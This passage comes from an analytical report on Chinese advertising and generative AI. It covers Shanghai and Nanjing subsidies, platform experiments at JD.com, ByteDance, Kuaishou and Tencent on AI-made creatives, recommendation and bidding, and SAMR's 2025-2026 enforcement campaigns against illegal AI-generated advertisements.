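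The company would probably receive somewhat less than 6.6 million yuan, because all the rates are maximums and the city's calculation excludes value-added tax for companies that can reclaim it. If the 18 million yuan includes tax at 6%, a common rate for technology services, the grants come to about 6.2 million. For compute, the company also has to submit logs of each task, with start and end times to the second, which make idle rented capacity easy to spot.

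A small start-up could receive more under the general AI scheme, which lets the city and district together cover up to 100% of its compute rent for up to a year. In the example, that would add 7 million yuan.

### The advertising fund

Shanghai also has a fund reserved for advertising. Under the fund's May 2025 rules, the city can pay up to 6 million yuan for a major demonstration project, with exceptions for especially important ones. It pays up to 20% of the investment in a smaller "key project", capped at 3 million yuan. The rules mention new technology but not AI. By April 2026, the fund gave priority to projects that use AI, according to its application guide, the Shanghai regulator's *上海市服务业发展引导资金支持广告方向申报指南（2026—2027年）* (2026).

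Under the guide, most districts must at least match the city's contribution, while Chongming, Jinshan and Fengxian need to add only half as much. This probably explains the 12 million yuan limit for advertising agents, with 6 million from the city and 6 million from the district. Applicants must also show that they can finance 60% of the project themselves, which leaves at most 40% for grants. A company therefore needs a project worth at least 30 million yuan to receive the full 12 million. The city pays no more than 40% of its grant at the start and the rest once the finished project passes inspection.

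The company in the example cannot use the fund to top up its vouchers, because the fund excludes projects that already have municipal money. It could submit a second project, but the fund supports only one project per applicant each year.

In 2025 the fund awarded 98.85 million yuan to 45 projects, an average of 2.2 million. The largest grant was 12 million, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils policies to boost digital advertising industry* (2026). The city also counted 34 AI advertising projects that received support that year, for work such as creative agents, targeting algorithms and digital humans. It is unclear from the announcement how many of these were among the fund's 45 projects. If all of them were, three quarters of the fund's awards went to AI.

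The vouchers seem to have been slower to reach the industry. In April 2026 the Shanghai regulator answered a city legislator's proposals for helping digital advertising in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0676号代表建议的答复* (2026). It wrote that it would next work with the economy and informatisation commission to arrange subsidies for advertising companies' compute, training material and models, which it had announced almost eight months earlier. Some advertising companies may have applied through the general scheme in the meantime, but the reply gives no figure for them, although it gives many for the fund and for loans.

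Loans were the larger source of finance. By the end of March 2026, banks had lent 4.23 billion yuan to 883 companies under a product designed for digital advertising, an average of about 4.8 million yuan each. The companies can spend this money on things other than AI. Interest subsidies were much smaller. By the end of 2025, nine advertising companies had received a total of 390,200 yuan through a programme for cultural businesses.

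### Nanjing and Gansu

In November 2025, Jiangbei New Area, a development zone in Nanjing, adopted its own grants for 2026 to 2028. Its administrative committee pays up to 50% of the cost of compute, capped at 3 million yuan a year. The company from the Shanghai example would get 3 million yuan toward its 10 million yuan of rent, the same as in a Shanghai district that pays the full 30%. Jiangbei's grant would be larger than that district's for a company with lower rent and smaller for one with higher rent.

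Jiangbei offers up to 5 million yuan to companies that develop their own models, if these attract other businesses to the area. It has no separate grants for deploying another company's model or buying training material. It also plans an investment fund of at least 500 million yuan for digital advertising. If a national, provincial or city policy covers the same thing, a company gets only the higher amount.

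Jiangbei ties some of its funding to revenue growth. A company whose yearly revenue reaches 20 million yuan for the first time receives 0.5% of it, or 100,000 yuan, and in later years 1% of any increase. National rules allow the cultural construction fee, a levy on advertising businesses, to be cut by at most half. Shanghai has cut it by half and has asked SAMR and other central bodies for permission to go further. Jiangbei gets around the limit by collecting the fee and refunding all of it.

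Gansu, a much poorer province in the north-west, issued guidance on advertising in May 2025, three months before AI Plus. The provincial government encourages traditional media and advertising companies to make content with generative AI and to use algorithms for targeting and measurement. It also wants regulators to use AI for monitoring. These aims are close to Shanghai's, but the guidance sets no grant amounts. It refers companies to existing tax relief and the province's loan platform, and assigns each task to a list of departments.

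An advertising company in Gansu may need little help to use AI if it relies on the large platforms' tools. The grants matter more to companies that want to develop their own systems, which now have another reason to choose Shanghai or Nanjing. That works against SAMR's 2022 plan to develop advertising more evenly across the country. Lin reported that the combined share of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Zhejiang in national advertising revenue fell by 5.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, but most of those years came before these grants.

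### Whether the subsidies raised output or the use of AI

The public figures show how much money Shanghai awarded and how many projects it supported, but not whether the companies made more advertisements or used more AI than they would have without the money.

Part of the money may have gone to work that would have happened anyway. Apart from research and planning, the fund accepts only projects already under way, and the vouchers reimburse bills that the company has already paid. A company may have started because it expected a grant, but officials cannot tell this from the application.

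Shanghai's advertising revenue is also weak evidence of the support's effect. The Shanghai regulator reports revenue of 410.8 billion yuan for 2025, up 12.8%. The fund's 98.85 million yuan is about 0.02% of that, so even if each yuan granted had brought in ten yuan of new revenue, the effect would barely show. A large effect in 2025 is also unlikely because the twelve measures appeared in September and the fund holds back most of each grant until the project is finished.

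Shanghai's growth rate for 2025 is uncertain. Qian gives the city's 2024 revenue as 335.1 billion yuan, which would make the growth almost 23%. For 12.8% to be right, the 2024 figure would have to be about 364 billion. Perhaps the city revised it or changed which companies it counted. National revenue grew by 32.6% on SAMR's doubtful figures, faster than Shanghai's on either calculation. Even if Shanghai, which had the most generous AI programme, did grow more slowly than the country as a whole, that wouldn't show that the subsidies were to blame.

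Reported revenue can also change without any change in advertising. In its reply, the Shanghai regulator mentions complaints that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and other platforms had changed their invoicing rules, with large effects on the companies they deal with. A change in who invoices whom can change how much advertising revenue each company reports. Grants like Jiangbei's can also shift reported revenue between cities, because the statistics go by a company's legal seat. An agency that moves to Nanjing for the subsidies raises Nanjing's total and lowers another city's.

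The national development index does not show what state support achieved. Li reports that the economy, technology and policy together supported the industry's growth in 2025, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Global Trade Alert's *State aid to support the innovative development of the advertising industry* (2025) rates four parts of Shanghai's package as "certainly harmful", but this database tracks discrimination against foreign companies, and its rating does not measure the subsidies' results.

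The experience of one AI start-up outside advertising suggests that location may matter more than grants. Infinigence AI grew from seven employees to more than 200 in the two years after it moved into a government-backed AI centre in Shanghai. Fan's *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* reports that Xia Lixue, who runs the company, credits the growth less to individual subsidies than to being near computing power, suppliers and engineers. If the same is true of advertising, the parks in the 2022 plan may do more good than the vouchers. But this is one executive's view, and the centre is itself a form of state support.

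Shanghai could learn more about the fund's effect from its own records. Applicants report their expected revenue, profit, jobs, customers and technical results, but the application form has no standard measure of AI use or of how many advertisements a company makes. The city could easily add both. The districts also rank the projects they send to the city, so officials could compare companies that narrowly won a grant with similar ones that narrowly missed it. If the winners later used much more AI than the others, that would be much better evidence than the city's total revenue.

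## How Chinese platforms put generative AI into advertising, 2023 to 2026

Sellers that do not build their own AI systems can use those that shopping sites and video apps provide. Engineers at the large platforms have published papers on four uses of generative AI: making pictures and videos, choosing which advertisement to show, bidding in auctions, and presenting goods in livestreams.

The evidence for the first three uses comes from live tests, in which the platform divides its users, products or advertisers into groups, runs a different system for each and compares the results. The size of a gain depends heavily on which system the new one was compared with, as JD.com's work on pictures shows.

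### Pictures made to attract clicks

Placing a product in an attractive AI-generated scene doesn't reliably get more clicks, so JD.com, one of China's largest shopping sites, trained a system called CAIG on click data. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The system starts with a photograph of the product and details such as its title, category and price. A language model that can also read images writes a description of a suitable background. An image generator then draws that background around the product without changing the product.

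JD.com trained a second model, the reward model, to recognise which of two past advertisements for the same product had the higher click-through rate. The pairs came from the same product because people click on water bottles and office chairs at very different rates, regardless of the picture. The language model then wrote two background descriptions for each of 32,000 products, and the reward model picked the one more likely to be clicked. JD.com used these choices to train the language model to write descriptions more like the winning ones.

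The reward model identified the better picture in 58.6% of JD.com's test pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This small advantage can still be useful over tens of thousands of comparisons, because many of the errors cancel out.

Ordinary training on clicks also led the model to use popular backgrounds where they did not belong. Advertising professionals judged that the background suited the product in 84% of cases before this training and 60% after it. JD.com added a training step that penalised descriptions that fitted the wrong product equally well, which kept the figure at 80%.

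In a one-week test across 44 product categories, with over 10 million views, CAIG's pictures had a click-through rate 7.4% higher than pictures from the same system without click training. In a separate test, with over 60 million views, adding the new pictures raised the rate by 2%. In October 2026, *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, by another JD.com team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared CAIG with the advertisements' existing pictures and reported a gain of 0.20%.

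These results are compatible because the 7.4% measures what click training adds to an AI system, while the 0.20% measures what a seller gains by replacing an existing picture with one of CAIG's. The 0.20% is the relevant figure for a seller who already has a decent picture. A seller with no picture would save the cost of a designer, which none of these percentages measures.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that it was better to edit a good picture than to create a new one. A model recorded 51 features of more than 550,000 advertising images, such as composition and wording, and statistical tests linked 28 of them to clicks. The team trained a second model to suggest changes to those features in an advertisement. Google's Gemini image model made the changes, and JD.com showed the results to its users. The team used the clicks to compile 68,704 pairs of better and worse suggestions for further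 training.

In a one-week test with about 20 million views, the edited pictures had a click-through rate 6.86% above the originals. This comparison is much more useful for sellers. However, suggestions from Gemini without any of JD.com's training achieved a gain of about 5.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the company's own click data. The team also describes the views as feedback for both training and evaluation. If the same pictures were used for both, the test would overstate the gain.

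JD.com expects the editing system to add 117 million yuan in revenue a year. If revenue rises in line with clicks, that implies the system applies to about 1.7 billion yuan of advertising, or roughly 0.1% of the internet advertising revenue that SAMR counted for 2025.

Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao has tested using AI to judge existing pictures. *Creative4U* (2025) compares a conventional method, which tries several pictures and gradually shows the successful ones more often, with a model that reasons about which picture is better. In month-long tests, the model's choices raised the click-through rate by 1.3% when Taobao's usual ranking software made the final selection, and by 2.4% when it did not. Purchases per click rose less, by 0.35% and 0.96%.

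All these systems look for the picture that works best on average. *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a JD.com model that instead produces a picture and text for one particular person. It selects the person's past clicks on similar products and imitates the styles and wording that seem to have appealed to them. The team trained it on the click histories of 1.1 million users and scored it by how closely its output resembled an advertisement the user had clicked on. This resemblance is only indirect evidence that the personalised version would get more clicks. The tool would also be impractical for medicines and health food, since every personal version would need its own official approval.

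### Videos assembled or generated by AI

JD.com's video system mostly reuses real footage. *CutAgent* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model uses a product's details, pictures and a summary of its reviews to plan the advertisement's scenes, their order, and the style of the script, voice and music. A second program writes the script from this plan, selects clips from the 90 to 120 available for the product, and adds a synthetic voice, subtitles and music. It then checks the finished video for problems such as a missing selling point or narration that does not match the picture, corrects them, and stores the corrections for use with similar products.

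The planning model learned from about 70,000 past advertisements and their click-through rates. It first learned to imitate the top fifth. It then wrote eight plans for each product, and each plan's score was based 60% on predicted clicks, 25% on correct format and 15% on variety. No part of the score depends on whether the script is true, so if a seller lists a false selling point, the system is likely to present it well.

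The live test ran for a week and covered 430 products and more than 10 million views. CutAgent's videos had a click-through rate of 2.21%, compared with 1.98% for an earlier AI editor called AutoCut, a relative gain of about 12%. All eight alternatives in the test were also AI systems, so it didn't compare CutAgent with human editors.

ByteDance's system for TikTok, described in *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026), can also generate new footage. It starts with the advertiser's product information and existing material, including how well that material performed. A model chooses from more than a dozen strategies, such as changing the music, recombining clips or generating scenes in the style of a successful advertisement. It then writes detailed instructions for ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 and its editing tools.

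Raw click rates from ByteDance's normal advertising system are a poor guide to a video's quality, because the system shows some videos far more than others, and to different people. To collect fairer click data for training, the company reserved part of its traffic for groups of 12 AI-made videos for the same product and showed them at random. It used only videos with at least 1,000 views. Even so, at a click-through rate of 2%, a thousand views bring about 20 clicks, and chance decides many of the comparisons. That probably helps explain why a reward model trained on almost a million pairs still identified the better video only 61% of the time.

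After this training, the click-through rate was 2.72% higher and the conversion rate 2.63% higher than with a version that had only learned to imitate a larger model. Together, the two gains mean about 5.4% more conversions per view. Conversions weighted by advertisers' bids rose by 9.61%, and Bu and colleagues attribute this larger gain to better source material from advertisers who bid high. An earlier comparison found that the version without this training already got 3.48% more clicks than TikTok's older, largely manual set-up.

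The test videos skipped the normal auction, so the figures measure how viewers responded but not how often the videos would have won a place. The figures are also only indirect evidence about China, where ByteDance runs Douyin instead of TikTok.

### What viewers prefer and what they click on

People do not necessarily click on the advertisements they rate highest. Huang and colleagues asked 30 participants to choose between CutAgent's videos and those of the eight other systems, for 200 products. CutAgent won 60.4% of the choices. AutoCut did worst of the eight, winning only 34.6% of its comparisons with CutAgent, yet it had the highest click-through rate. Videos planned by Google's Gemini 3 Pro won 41.2% of theirs but had the lowest click-through rate, 1.03%. With about 200 choices per system, differences of a few points can easily be due to chance. But the eight systems' rankings by preference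 and by click-through rate are practically unrelated, when they should be similar if preference largely determined clicks.

ByteDance found the same gap with more data. Its staff trained a second reward model on 9,000 pairs of videos in which three human judges had all preferred the same video. The judges' criteria included coherence, consistency with the product and whether the video was clickbait. The model's choice matched the judges' on 69.5% of new pairs, but matched the video with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

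Bu and colleagues favour the explanation that most of the videos were already good enough, so the remaining differences in clicks came from the audience's tastes and the advertising system. Another possible explanation is that a judge watches the whole video, whereas a user scrolling through a feed may react to the first second. Clickbait also makes the two measures differ, because it attracts clicks but gets lower marks from a careful viewer.

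ByteDance responded by training on both measures, with 60% of the weight on clicks and 40% on quality. Judged by ByteDance's own reward models, this version beat the untrained one on predicted clicks in 60.5% of cases and on quality in 55.9%. A version trained only on clicks beat the untrained one in 61.0% and 51.7% of cases, respectively. Adding quality to the training therefore produced a clear improvement in quality with very little loss in predicted clicks.

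These experiments reveal little about the effect of the AI label. CutAgent and AgenticGen competed with other AI-made videos, so both sides would have carried the label and its effect would have largely cancelled out. JD.com's test is more informative because its edited pictures competed with the originals. If JD.com labelled the edited pictures, the 6.86% gain already accounts for any clicks lost because of the label. To measure the label's effect, a platform would have to show the same advertisement with and without it, which Chinese law now makes difficult for realistic images and video.

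### Choosing which advertisement to show

In an advertising auction, the platform combines each bid with the predicted click-through and conversion rates. Tencent's video feed Weixin Channels, part of the messaging app WeChat, has tens of millions of advertisements, too many to evaluate in full every time somebody scrolls. Platforms have traditionally used a chain of models to narrow the list, doing the detailed calculation only for the last few candidates.

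A generative recommendation model replaces much of that chain, and it works like a language model that predicts the next word. Kuaishou, a short-video app that competes with Douyin, has described its version in the most detail. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system first gives each advertisement a code of three numbers, based on its video, product and advertiser. Similar advertisements get similar codes, so two kettle advertisements might have the same first two numbers and differ in the third.

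When a user opens the app, the model takes the user's profile and past behaviour as input and generates codes one number at a time. It builds hundreds of codes at once and drops the less promising ones at each step. The platform then finds the advertisements that match the finished codes and ranks them.

Kuaishou first trains the model on users' past actions, giving more weight to purchases than to clicks, and more weight to users who are worth more to advertisers. A second kind of training rewards the model for ranking the advertisements with the highest expected income per thousand views first. Kuaishou updates the model continuously, and a new advertisement can enter the index within seconds.

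Kuaishou has deployed this system, GR4AD, across all its advertising, serving more than 400 million users. In live tests it raised advertising revenue by up to 4.2% over the older chain of models. A successor raised revenue by another 3.07% (Xiao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*). If the two gains are cumulative, Kuaishou now earns roughly 7% more from the same traffic than it would with the older models.

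Some other tests have produced similar gains, and others much smaller ones. *DAS* (2025) describes an earlier Kuaishou method for giving advertisements better codes. *GFlowGR* (2025) describes a way of training the model for Taobao's search advertisements, and *UniVA* (2026) describes a system for Tencent's Weixin Channels. Tencent measured gains in gross merchandise volume (GMV), the value of the goods sold.

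| Test | Platform | Traffic and duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAS* | Kuaishou | 10%, several weeks | Revenue per view +3.48% |
| *GFlowGR* | Taobao search | 10%, 15 days | Revenue +0.43% |
| *UniVA*, first version | Weixin Channels | 20%, 5 days | GMV +0.22% |
| *UniVA*, larger version | Weixin Channels | 20%, 5 days | GMV +0.36% |

The switch to a generative model explains only part of these gains. When Kuaishou tried a general-purpose generative recommender on its advertisements, revenue rose by 1.68%. Most of the remaining gain, which totalled 4.2%, came from training the model to favour valuable advertisements. *DAS* attributes 2.69 points of its 3.48% gain to using the new codes in the older, non-generative models, and 0.79 points to a generative one. Tencent's figures in the table are for early versions, and the gains grew substantially once the codes reflected commercial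 value.

The same thing happened outside advertising. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative model for Kuaishou's ordinary video feed. Without a reward model, it performed about as well as the old system, with users spending 0.01% more time in the app. When a reward model selected from its recommendations, the increase was 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the Lite version.

Xiao and colleagues found that only about 2% of the ten most valuable advertisements for a view were also among the ten that the model rated most likely, and that correcting for value raised this to 30%. The correction does not necessarily make advertisements less relevant to users, since the value calculation includes the chance that users will click and buy. Xue and colleagues report that Kuaishou's conversion rate rose by 10.17% with the first system. But the value also includes the advertiser's bid,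 so the model learns to favor advertisers who pay more.

It is less clear whether advertisers gain as much as the platform. *GPR* (2025) describes another generative system, which Tencent introduced on Weixin Channels in five steps. The first step raised GMV by 2.11% and costs by 3.29%. If "costs" means what advertisers paid, each yuan of advertising bought about 1% less in sales than before. The next four steps each raised GMV by more than costs. Over all five, GMV rose by about 4.8% and costs by 4.2%, so each yuan bought slightly more in sales than before the first step, and Tencent received most of the extra money advertisers spent.

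New and small advertisers seem to have gained more than others. Kuaishou reports that it showed 17.5% more advertising from small and medium-sized businesses after the change. At Tencent, the first step raised GMV by 2.97% for new advertisements and 1.65% for the rest. In the Taobao test, revenue from newly listed products rose by 4.0%, almost ten times the overall gain. Older systems need a record of clicks to place an advertisement well, whereas a code based on content lets the model treat a new kettle advertisement like similar ones that succeeded.

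### Bidding with a plan for the whole day

Suppose the kettle seller gives the bidding software a budget for one day. The software estimates what each view is worth to the seller and bids that amount multiplied by a factor. The budget runs out before the evening shoppers arrive if the factor is too high, but if it is too low, the seller loses auctions and has money left at the end of the day. Prices change all day, so the software adjusts the factor at regular intervals.

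Many automated bidders learn each bid adjustment separately, based on its predicted reward. A generative bidder instead produces a plan for spending the budget over the whole day. It learns from the spending patterns and results of past campaigns. The platform then requests a plan associated with an excellent result, and a second model calculates the factor needed to follow that plan.

To do better than past campaigns, the platform has to ask the model for a result higher than any in the records, but the model has no examples of plans that good to learn from. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (Mou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for Taobao with a third model that scores proposed plans. Training rewards the planning model for high-scoring plans but penalises plans that differ too much from those in the records, because their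 scores are unreliable. Without these limits, some of the planning model's plans overspent and others left much of the budget unused.

Alibaba trained the system on 200,000 records from 10,000 advertisers and tested it with 6,000 advertisers over 19 days. GMV was 3.0% higher than with DiffBid, a generative bidder from 2024, and spending was 1.1% higher, so GMV per yuan of advertising rose by almost 2%. Against an older, non-generative bidder, GMV rose by 3.4% while spending fell by 0.8%. The gain was also about 3% for 4,000 advertisers whose records had not been used in training, which makes it less likely that the system had just memorised particular campaigns.

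This is better evidence that advertisers benefit than a rise in the platform's revenue would be, because it measures sales against what the advertisers spent. It still doesn't show what happens when everybody has the same software. In the test, an advertiser with the new bidding software could win good slots from competitors with older software. If all kettle sellers use the new software, they bid equally well for the same slots, and part of the advantage disappears. Some of the gain could remain, for example if budgets last longer and sellers reach buyers who weren't worth bidding on before.

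*AIGB-R1* (2026) and *LBM* (2026) propose the next step, which is to use large language models as bidders, in the hope that general knowledge will help where campaign records are thin. *LBM* warns that a language model that merely receives the numbers as text tends to choose poor bids, which waste the budget or win too few views. A platform could also lose its advertisers' trust if the model often behaves oddly. Mistakes are harder to stop in bidding than in making pictures, because a person can reject a bad picture before it runs, but the software has already spent the money by the time anybody notices a bad bid.

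### Synthetic presenters and their assistants

In livestream sales, generative AI produces speech, mainly from a product's details and viewers' comments. Earlier virtual hosts mostly read out a script. *Ottilie* (2026) describes a virtual host that answers viewers. It was developed and evaluated with Chinese livestreams for beauty products and later used in English on the streaming site Twitch. Its designers want it to treat each comment as a chance to sell. If a viewer asked whether a cream suits dry skin, for instance, the host would answer and then give a reason to buy.

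*Ottilie* puts the value of China's livestream shopping at $844 billion in 2025, with 81% of shoppers taking part, and cites conversion rates up to ten times those of ordinary online shops. Those conversion rates are weak evidence of how well synthetic hosts sell, because people who choose to watch a sales broadcast are already more interested in buying than people who come across a product page.

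AI can also help a human host. *Click-to-Ask* (2026), from the phone maker OPPO, describes an assistant that turns product information into a sales script before the broadcast and drafts answers to viewers' questions during it. A filter checks both the script and the answers for prohibited terms. This is sensible protection against phrases that are illegal in themselves, such as a promise that a health food cures a disease, but it helps much less against false claims in permitted words, such as the wrong battery life for a phone.

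Research on viewers' responses to AI sellers is mostly favourable. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025), a study of AI entertainers, reviews this work and reports that virtual hosts can compete commercially with human ones and influence what people buy. The results vary with how human and how emotionally expressive the host appears. That may be a problem under the 2026 rules for livestreams, which require sellers to keep reminding viewers that AI made the host. These reminders should reduce sales if a host sells well because viewers half forget that it is artificial, but they may not matter if viewers simply want quick, clear answers.

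### Whether a platform's gain is also the economy's

The live tests are good evidence that generative AI brings the platforms more clicks and revenue. They covered millions of views and ran comparison groups at the same time, which rules out many other explanations, such as a holiday or a price change. But the gain could shrink for several reasons when a system moves from a test to the whole platform, and the gain to the economy could be smaller still.

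Advertisers' budgets can distort tests of a new advertising system. Suppose the system runs for 10% of users and is better at spending advertisers' money. Unless the platform divides each budget between the groups, money spent on that 10% is no longer available for the other 90%. Revenue from the test group rises and revenue from the other group falls, so the gap between them exaggerates the benefit. Once everyone has the new system, revenue can grow only if advertisers increase their budgets or had been leaving part of them unspent.

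The extra sales may also be taken from other sellers, or be sales that the seller would have made anyway. If the kettle seller's new video wins a customer who would otherwise have bought a competitor's kettle, the total number of kettles sold in the country stays the same. The customer might even have found and bought the same kettle through an ordinary search, in which case the seller paid for advertising it didn't need to make the sale. The published tests compare one way of advertising with another. To find out whether advertising increases total sales, a platform would have to show some users no advertisement for the product and compare their total purchases, including those from other sellers, with the purchases of users who saw one.

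They also leave out whether buyers were better informed. A higher conversion rate can mean that the advertisement reached the right people or that it misled buyers. Comparing refunds, complaints and repeat purchases across test groups would help distinguish these cases, and shopping platforms already have this data for their own sales. ByteDance's penalty for clickbait partly addresses the problem, but it relies on judges who see the video but not the product.

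Generative AI probably contributed to the growth that SAMR reported for 2025, but it would explain little of it even on the platforms' own figures. If every internet platform had gained 4.2% that year, as Kuaishou did when it replaced its old recommendation system, the extra revenue would have been about 55 billion yuan. SAMR's total for the industry rose by about 500 billion. Better pictures, videos and bidding would raise the 55 billion estimate, while competition between platforms for the same budgets would lower it.

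## The campaign against illegal AI advertising, December 2025 to June 2026

SAMR launched a six-month campaign against illegal internet advertising in April 2026, about two months before the Opinions appeared, and made AI-generated advertisements one of its six targets. Over the winter it had worked on a related problem, advertisements based on bad evidence. In both efforts, SAMR told platforms and local regulators which breaches to look for first and how to apply existing articles of law to them, but it did not change the law.

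### Statistics that a model made up

On 12 December 2025, SAMR published draft guidelines on advertisements that cite third-party test results, surveys, rankings or quotations, and took comments until 12 January. AI was a side issue in the draft. The main issue, as Wang Shaoxi describes it in the newspaper Legal Daily, was that companies pay for a custom report that ranks them "first" in some narrow field, then put the qualifications in small print.

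The draft, printed in full in Zhitongcaijing's *The General Administration of Market Regulation seeks public comments* (2025), requires advertisers to prove everything they cite. They must name the institution behind a figure, or the title and author of a document, and the document must exist and be traceable. As under the Advertising Law, forged or unverifiable evidence makes the advertisement false. Agencies and publishers must check the supporting documents and reject any advertisement whose evidence has no source.

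Under paragraph 17, regulators should treat AI-generated data or conclusions in an advertisement as the advertiser's own evidence, not as a citation. Suppose the kettle company asks a language model for advertising copy and gets back "boils water 30% faster than other kettles". The company cannot cite the model as its source and has to prove the 30% itself. If the figure holds only under certain conditions, the advertisement has to state them in readable text. If the model also invented a laboratory to go with the figure, the advertisement cites a forged source and is false.

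An odd side effect of the paragraph is that nothing in the draft would make the company tell viewers where the 30% came from, because advertisers do not have to name a source for their own evidence. The burden of proof matters only when somebody asks for the proof. A company that presents its own evidence badly but invents nothing would face a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan under Article 59.

SAMR had issued the final guidelines by 12 June 2026. Its announcement confirms the rules on the burden of proof and small print but does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the final version kept paragraph 17.

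SAMR acted on the wider problem before the final text was issued. On 13 March it began a six-month campaign against misleading small print, missing warnings and unverifiable citations, according to DLA Piper's *China Launches Six Month Enforcement Campaign Targeting Advertising Cautionary Statements* (2026).

### Shanghai's guidance to platforms

Shanghai went into much more detail about AI. On 31 December 2025, the Shanghai regulator issued guidance on platform advertising to its district offices, with a separate part on AI. That part begins by encouraging platforms to make advertisements with generative AI, in line with the city's subsidies for the technology, and the rest covers limits.

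Anyone who publishes an advertisement with AI-generated content must declare it prominently, in words such as "this advertisement was generated by AI". A synthetic presenter needs a separate notice and must be clearly distinguishable from a real person. The separate notice is more informative than the national label, because viewers who see "AI-generated" in the corner of a video cannot tell whether the presenter is artificial or only the background.

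The Shanghai regulator also bans AI-made advertisements that impersonate someone or pose as an expert, scholar, doctor or teacher. The ban extends beyond health products, so it would also cover an invented doctor who recommends a mattress. If a synthetic presenter has a real person's face, that person's permission must specify the kinds of advertisement, the platforms and the period of use. Training a model on a person's face or voice to generate advertisements also requires permission.

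Platforms are to screen advertisements with AI, have people review the results and make spot checks afterwards. For medicines, health food and other products that need official approval, they must ask for a valid approval number before publication and refuse any advertisement that differs from the approved version. The Shanghai regulator also encourages them to stop serious offenders from returning under a new account. This is sensible because an advertiser who can generate a new video in minutes loses little when a platform deletes the old one.

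The guidance sets no fines of its own. Shanghai's officials plan to enforce it through training, advice and summoning companies for talks. To fine the mattress seller, they would still have to show that the advertisement breaks the Advertising Law, most likely by misleading buyers with a fake doctor.

### The April notice and the six tasks

SAMR published its national notice on governing the "internet advertising ecosystem" on 23 April 2026. The notice is dated 15 April, and Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect on the day it was published. SAMR used "internet advertising ecosystem", a new phrase, to mean that regulators should deal with the whole chain of companies behind an advertisement, not only with individual offenders.

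LexisNexis' *SAMR to Deepen the Governance of the Internet Advertising Ecosystem* (2026) lists five areas of work: improving the regulatory system, making platforms take more responsibility, supervising key sectors and new kinds of business more closely, improving monitoring technology and enforcement, and guiding the values that advertisements promote. These are long-term aims, and most could have appeared in any SAMR plan of the past five years.

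The accompanying list of campaign tasks is more concrete. SAMR dated it 20 April, which puts the end of the six months in about late October. The tasks are:

- **Orientation** (导向), the official term for the political and moral message of an advertisement. Typical breaches are using the name of a state body, sexual innuendo and superstition.
- **Livestream shopping.**
- **AI-generated advertising.**
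- **Pop-ups**, which users must be able to close with one click.
- **"Matrix" advertising**, in which a company spreads its advertisements through a network of rented social media accounts.
- **Platform responsibility**, including liability for helping illegal advertisements to spread.

AI can be involved in all six, and a synthetic livestream host falls under two of the headings. Generative AI probably makes matrix advertising easier, because a company can give each rented account its own version of the same video, so viewers have less reason to suspect that one advertiser is behind all the accounts.

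SAMR gave fairly general reasons for the campaign. In its April statement, reprinted in English in GMT8 Press' *The State Administration for Market Regulation is comprehensively promoting the governance of*, it named the abuse of AI and the excessive pursuit of traffic as new problems, alongside older ones such as hype and a lack of creativity. It chose to start with a campaign against the breaches that the public complains about most and leave the slower work for later.

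### What the AI task requires

Platforms must "proactively intercept non-compliant content" and label AI-generated advertisements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on key tasks for rectifying* (2026).

To label an advertisement, a platform only needs to know whether AI made it, but to intercept an illegal one, it needs to know whether the claims are lawful. Detecting AI doesn't help much with that. Software can detect a missing approval number, a banned phrase or a celebrity's face, but it can't determine from a video whether a face cream works.

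The labelling duty already existed, so the campaign added pressure to comply but no new obligation. The instruction to look "proactively" for illegal AI-made advertisements may matter more. It cannot change the "knew or should have known" test for platforms, but a platform that received it from SAMR in April would probably find it harder to argue in June that it could not have known about an obvious case.

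SAMR also told local regulators to coordinate on cases that cross provincial borders. Such cases are a practical problem in online advertising, where the seller, the studio and the platform are often in three different provinces. Regulators are also to pursue agencies, publishers and endorsers as well as advertisers, and they may punish serious or repeated breaches more heavily, within the limits of the Advertising Law.

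SAMR also ordered a third campaign, running for six months from April, against false online promotion of food and health food, including claims that a product prevents or treats disease. A video in which a synthetic doctor sells capsules for high blood pressure falls under both April campaigns, and also under the March one if the doctor cites a study that cannot be found. Some cases may therefore appear in the results of more than one campaign.

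### The press conferences of 16 and 23 June

At SAMR's quarterly press conference on 16 June, spokesperson Wang Qiuping said the misuse of AI was one of the new problems becoming increasingly prominent in internet advertising, according to The Paper's *互联网广告滥用AI等新问题不断凸显* (2026). Wang then went through the five areas and the six tasks. Dai (2026), in *聚焦弹窗、AI广告乱象 市场监管总局出台互联网广告新规*, quotes Wang as hoping that development would not lose speed and regulation would not lose order.

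The press conference fell during the "618" sales, one of China's two biggest online shopping events of the year. SAMR had already named AI-generated advertising as an enforcement focus in October 2025, and Wang was repeating its April statement almost word for word, though MLex's *China tightens platform rules, flags AI-generated ad risks ahead of online sale* (2026) took the press conference as a sign of a new focus. The misuse may well have been growing, given how cheap the tools had become, but neither The Paper nor Dai reports any figure from Wang to support SAMR's impression that it was.

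A week later, on the day the full text of the Opinions appeared, SAMR held another press conference about advertising. Gu Baozhong, an inspector in its advertising department, gave a shorter list of priorities for the internet campaign: orientation, livestreams together with AI-generated advertising, and the responsibility of platforms. Gu also said there had been about 15,000 advertising cases so far that year.

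### Decided cases

Three decided cases show how regulators punished AI-made advertisements before and during the campaign. Two, which SAMR published in October 2025, involved AI-made figures and led to fines of 200,000 and 1.2 million yuan. If these fines were for false advertising, the smaller was the lowest fixed amount and the larger exceeded the ordinary fixed maximum. In that case, the regulator must have either judged the case with the larger fine serious or calculated that fine from large advertising fees.

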